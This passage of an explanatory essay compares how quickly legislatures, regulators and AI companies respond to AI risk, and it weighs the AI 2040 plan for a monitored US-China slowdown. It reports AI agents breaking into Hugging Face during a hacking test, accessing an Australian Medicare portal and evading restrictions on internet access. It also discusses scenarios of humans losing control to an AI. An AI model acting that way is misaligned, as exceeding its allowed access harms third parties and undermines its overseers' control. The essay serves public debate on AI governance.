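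Leicht doubts that the secrecy could last, because companies will soon seek investments worth a sizeable part of a large country's GDP, and he thinks secret military projects would not be enough to justify them. But he concedes that his model would be less persuasive if AI could greatly speed up its own research through better software. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a company can get from today's AI to superintelligence with the chips and money it already has. The backlash comes too late if it can, but the public has several chances to object if the company needs several more rounds of investment.

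The anger has arrived early, as the 2026 midterms showed, but so far it has affected election campaigns more than research. One proposal on Kokotajlo's list of smaller reforms would turn Leicht's second brake into law. Companies would have to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving only 20% for research. Such a rule would slow the development of a dangerous AI without slowing the response to it.

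### How quickly did institutions react in 2025 and 2026?

Congress made one of its quickest decisions about AI when it rejected a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it. Here the status quo advantage helped people who wanted to regulate AI, because the states kept the powers they already had. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

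The states took longer to use those powers. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the governor signed it that December, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In August 2024 Illinois adopted a law against discrimination by AI in employment, and employers had until January 2026 to comply. A year after adopting that law, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with immediate effect, so lawmakers chose the long waits in the other two laws.

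The federal government acted quickly in September 2026 by settling for a voluntary agreement. Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It didn't need a vote in Congress, but nobody can enforce it in court. In the European Union, legal duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine developers or order a model off the market until August 2026.

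A government can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI system accessed an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access. In AI 2027, roughly ten weeks pass between the leak of the memo and the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control.

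Companies reacted fastest once they knew about a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. By OpenAI's account, it traced the attack to its agents a week later, and on 18 August it announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks. On 20 September, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run, and within five days it said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

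| Response | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Agent evades restrictions, 20 September 2026 | Pause announced by 25 September | 5 days at most |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Pause announced 18 August | About 5 weeks |
| Senate's rejection of the ban on state laws | House passes the ban, 22 May 2025 | Senate vote, 1 July | Under 6 weeks |
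| Notice to the Australian government | Medicare portal access, June 2026 | 10 September | 10 to 15 weeks |
| Illinois employment law | Signed August 2024 | In force January 2026 | Almost 17 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed June 2025 | In force January 2027 | About 18 months |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Law proposed April 2021 | Powers begin August 2026 | Over 5 years |

This comparison understates how long the legislatures took, because it counts from when each state law was passed or signed rather than from when somebody first noticed the problem. Even so, the companies were many times faster, because they control the computers and don't need anyone else's agreement to stop.

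OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work despite having close competitors, which counts against the part of AI 2027 where OpenBrain's leaders ask why anyone would stop while winning. But the real companies were responding to break-ins that nobody could deny, while the evidence against Agent-4 was circumstantial. These pauses were also partial or short, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. An outsider would have needed a legislature, a regulator or a court to overrule them. In 2025 and 2026, friction therefore hindered outsiders trying to restrain AI companies much more than it hindered the companies.

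### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a delay that depends on governments acting in time. Like *AI 2027*, it is a detailed scenario, but it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China agree to slow down, delaying it until 2040.

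Scott Alexander's post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains how two governments that don't trust each other could make this work. They would locate an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, finding most in data centres too big to hide and the rest through sales records. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect, and new chips could go only there. Both countries would then set a common limit on how capable AI may become and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at the level of the best human experts and put AIs of that level to work, under guard, on making more powerful ones safe.

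This limit would take away the AI's status quo advantage. In October 2027, Agent-4's opponents needed a vote to stop it. Under the plan, companies could not build a more capable system until both governments agreed to raise the limit, so indecision would prevent it from being built. If researchers never learned how to make superintelligence safe, the pause could continue indefinitely.

But the agreement might not last. Alexander points out that New START expired in 2026 and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. He also warns that China could hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips, which the AI Futures Project thinks could produce a dangerous AI after more than a decade. Better hardware would eventually let people train such an AI almost anywhere. A failed pause could also make matters worse. Kokotajlo notes that the world would go on building data centres during the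 pause, so a new race might start with 10 or 100 times as much computing power. If the deal collapsed, the plan would therefore have governments destroy the data centres built since it began.

Rodriguez and Cox report that AI 2040's authors see a 5–20% chance that their plan or something like it will happen. Even if it did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites individual authors' lower estimates of 3–15% for the plan happening, and the project's own estimate of a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

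Friedman's complaint about this plan is much like Romero's about AI 2027, except that here the humans need everything to go smoothly. Congress controls legislation and spending, courts would hear claims from the owners of data centres, states influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate. A determined President could get round some of these checks with an executive agreement or emergency powers, just as an AI's allies could.

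The conflict of interests that Friedman describes would be harder to get round. China would want access to American research and time to catch up, which are the things Washington would be least willing to grant. Friedman adds that the plan needs monitoring systems working worldwide in about three years, and many of them don't exist yet.

Axios' *First look* mentions two political obstacles, a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China, and quotes Kokotajlo's answer: "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good." In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he said he partly regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. The scenario's AI Transparency Act of 2027, for example, doesn't stop the race. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because that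 may be easier and would make a deal with China more likely. He was encouraged that about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI down, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it.

Drafting the treaty would not cause a delay, because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a separate proposal, already includes the full text of an example agreement, with commentary. The greater danger is that governments will start too late. In the AI 2040 scenario, the winner of the 2028 presidential election chooses the policy and takes office on 20 January 2029. Kokotajlo's own median date for full automation of AI research is a few weeks earlier, at the end of 2028. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, so a President who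 began with none of it might be unable to check on China until 2030 or 2031.
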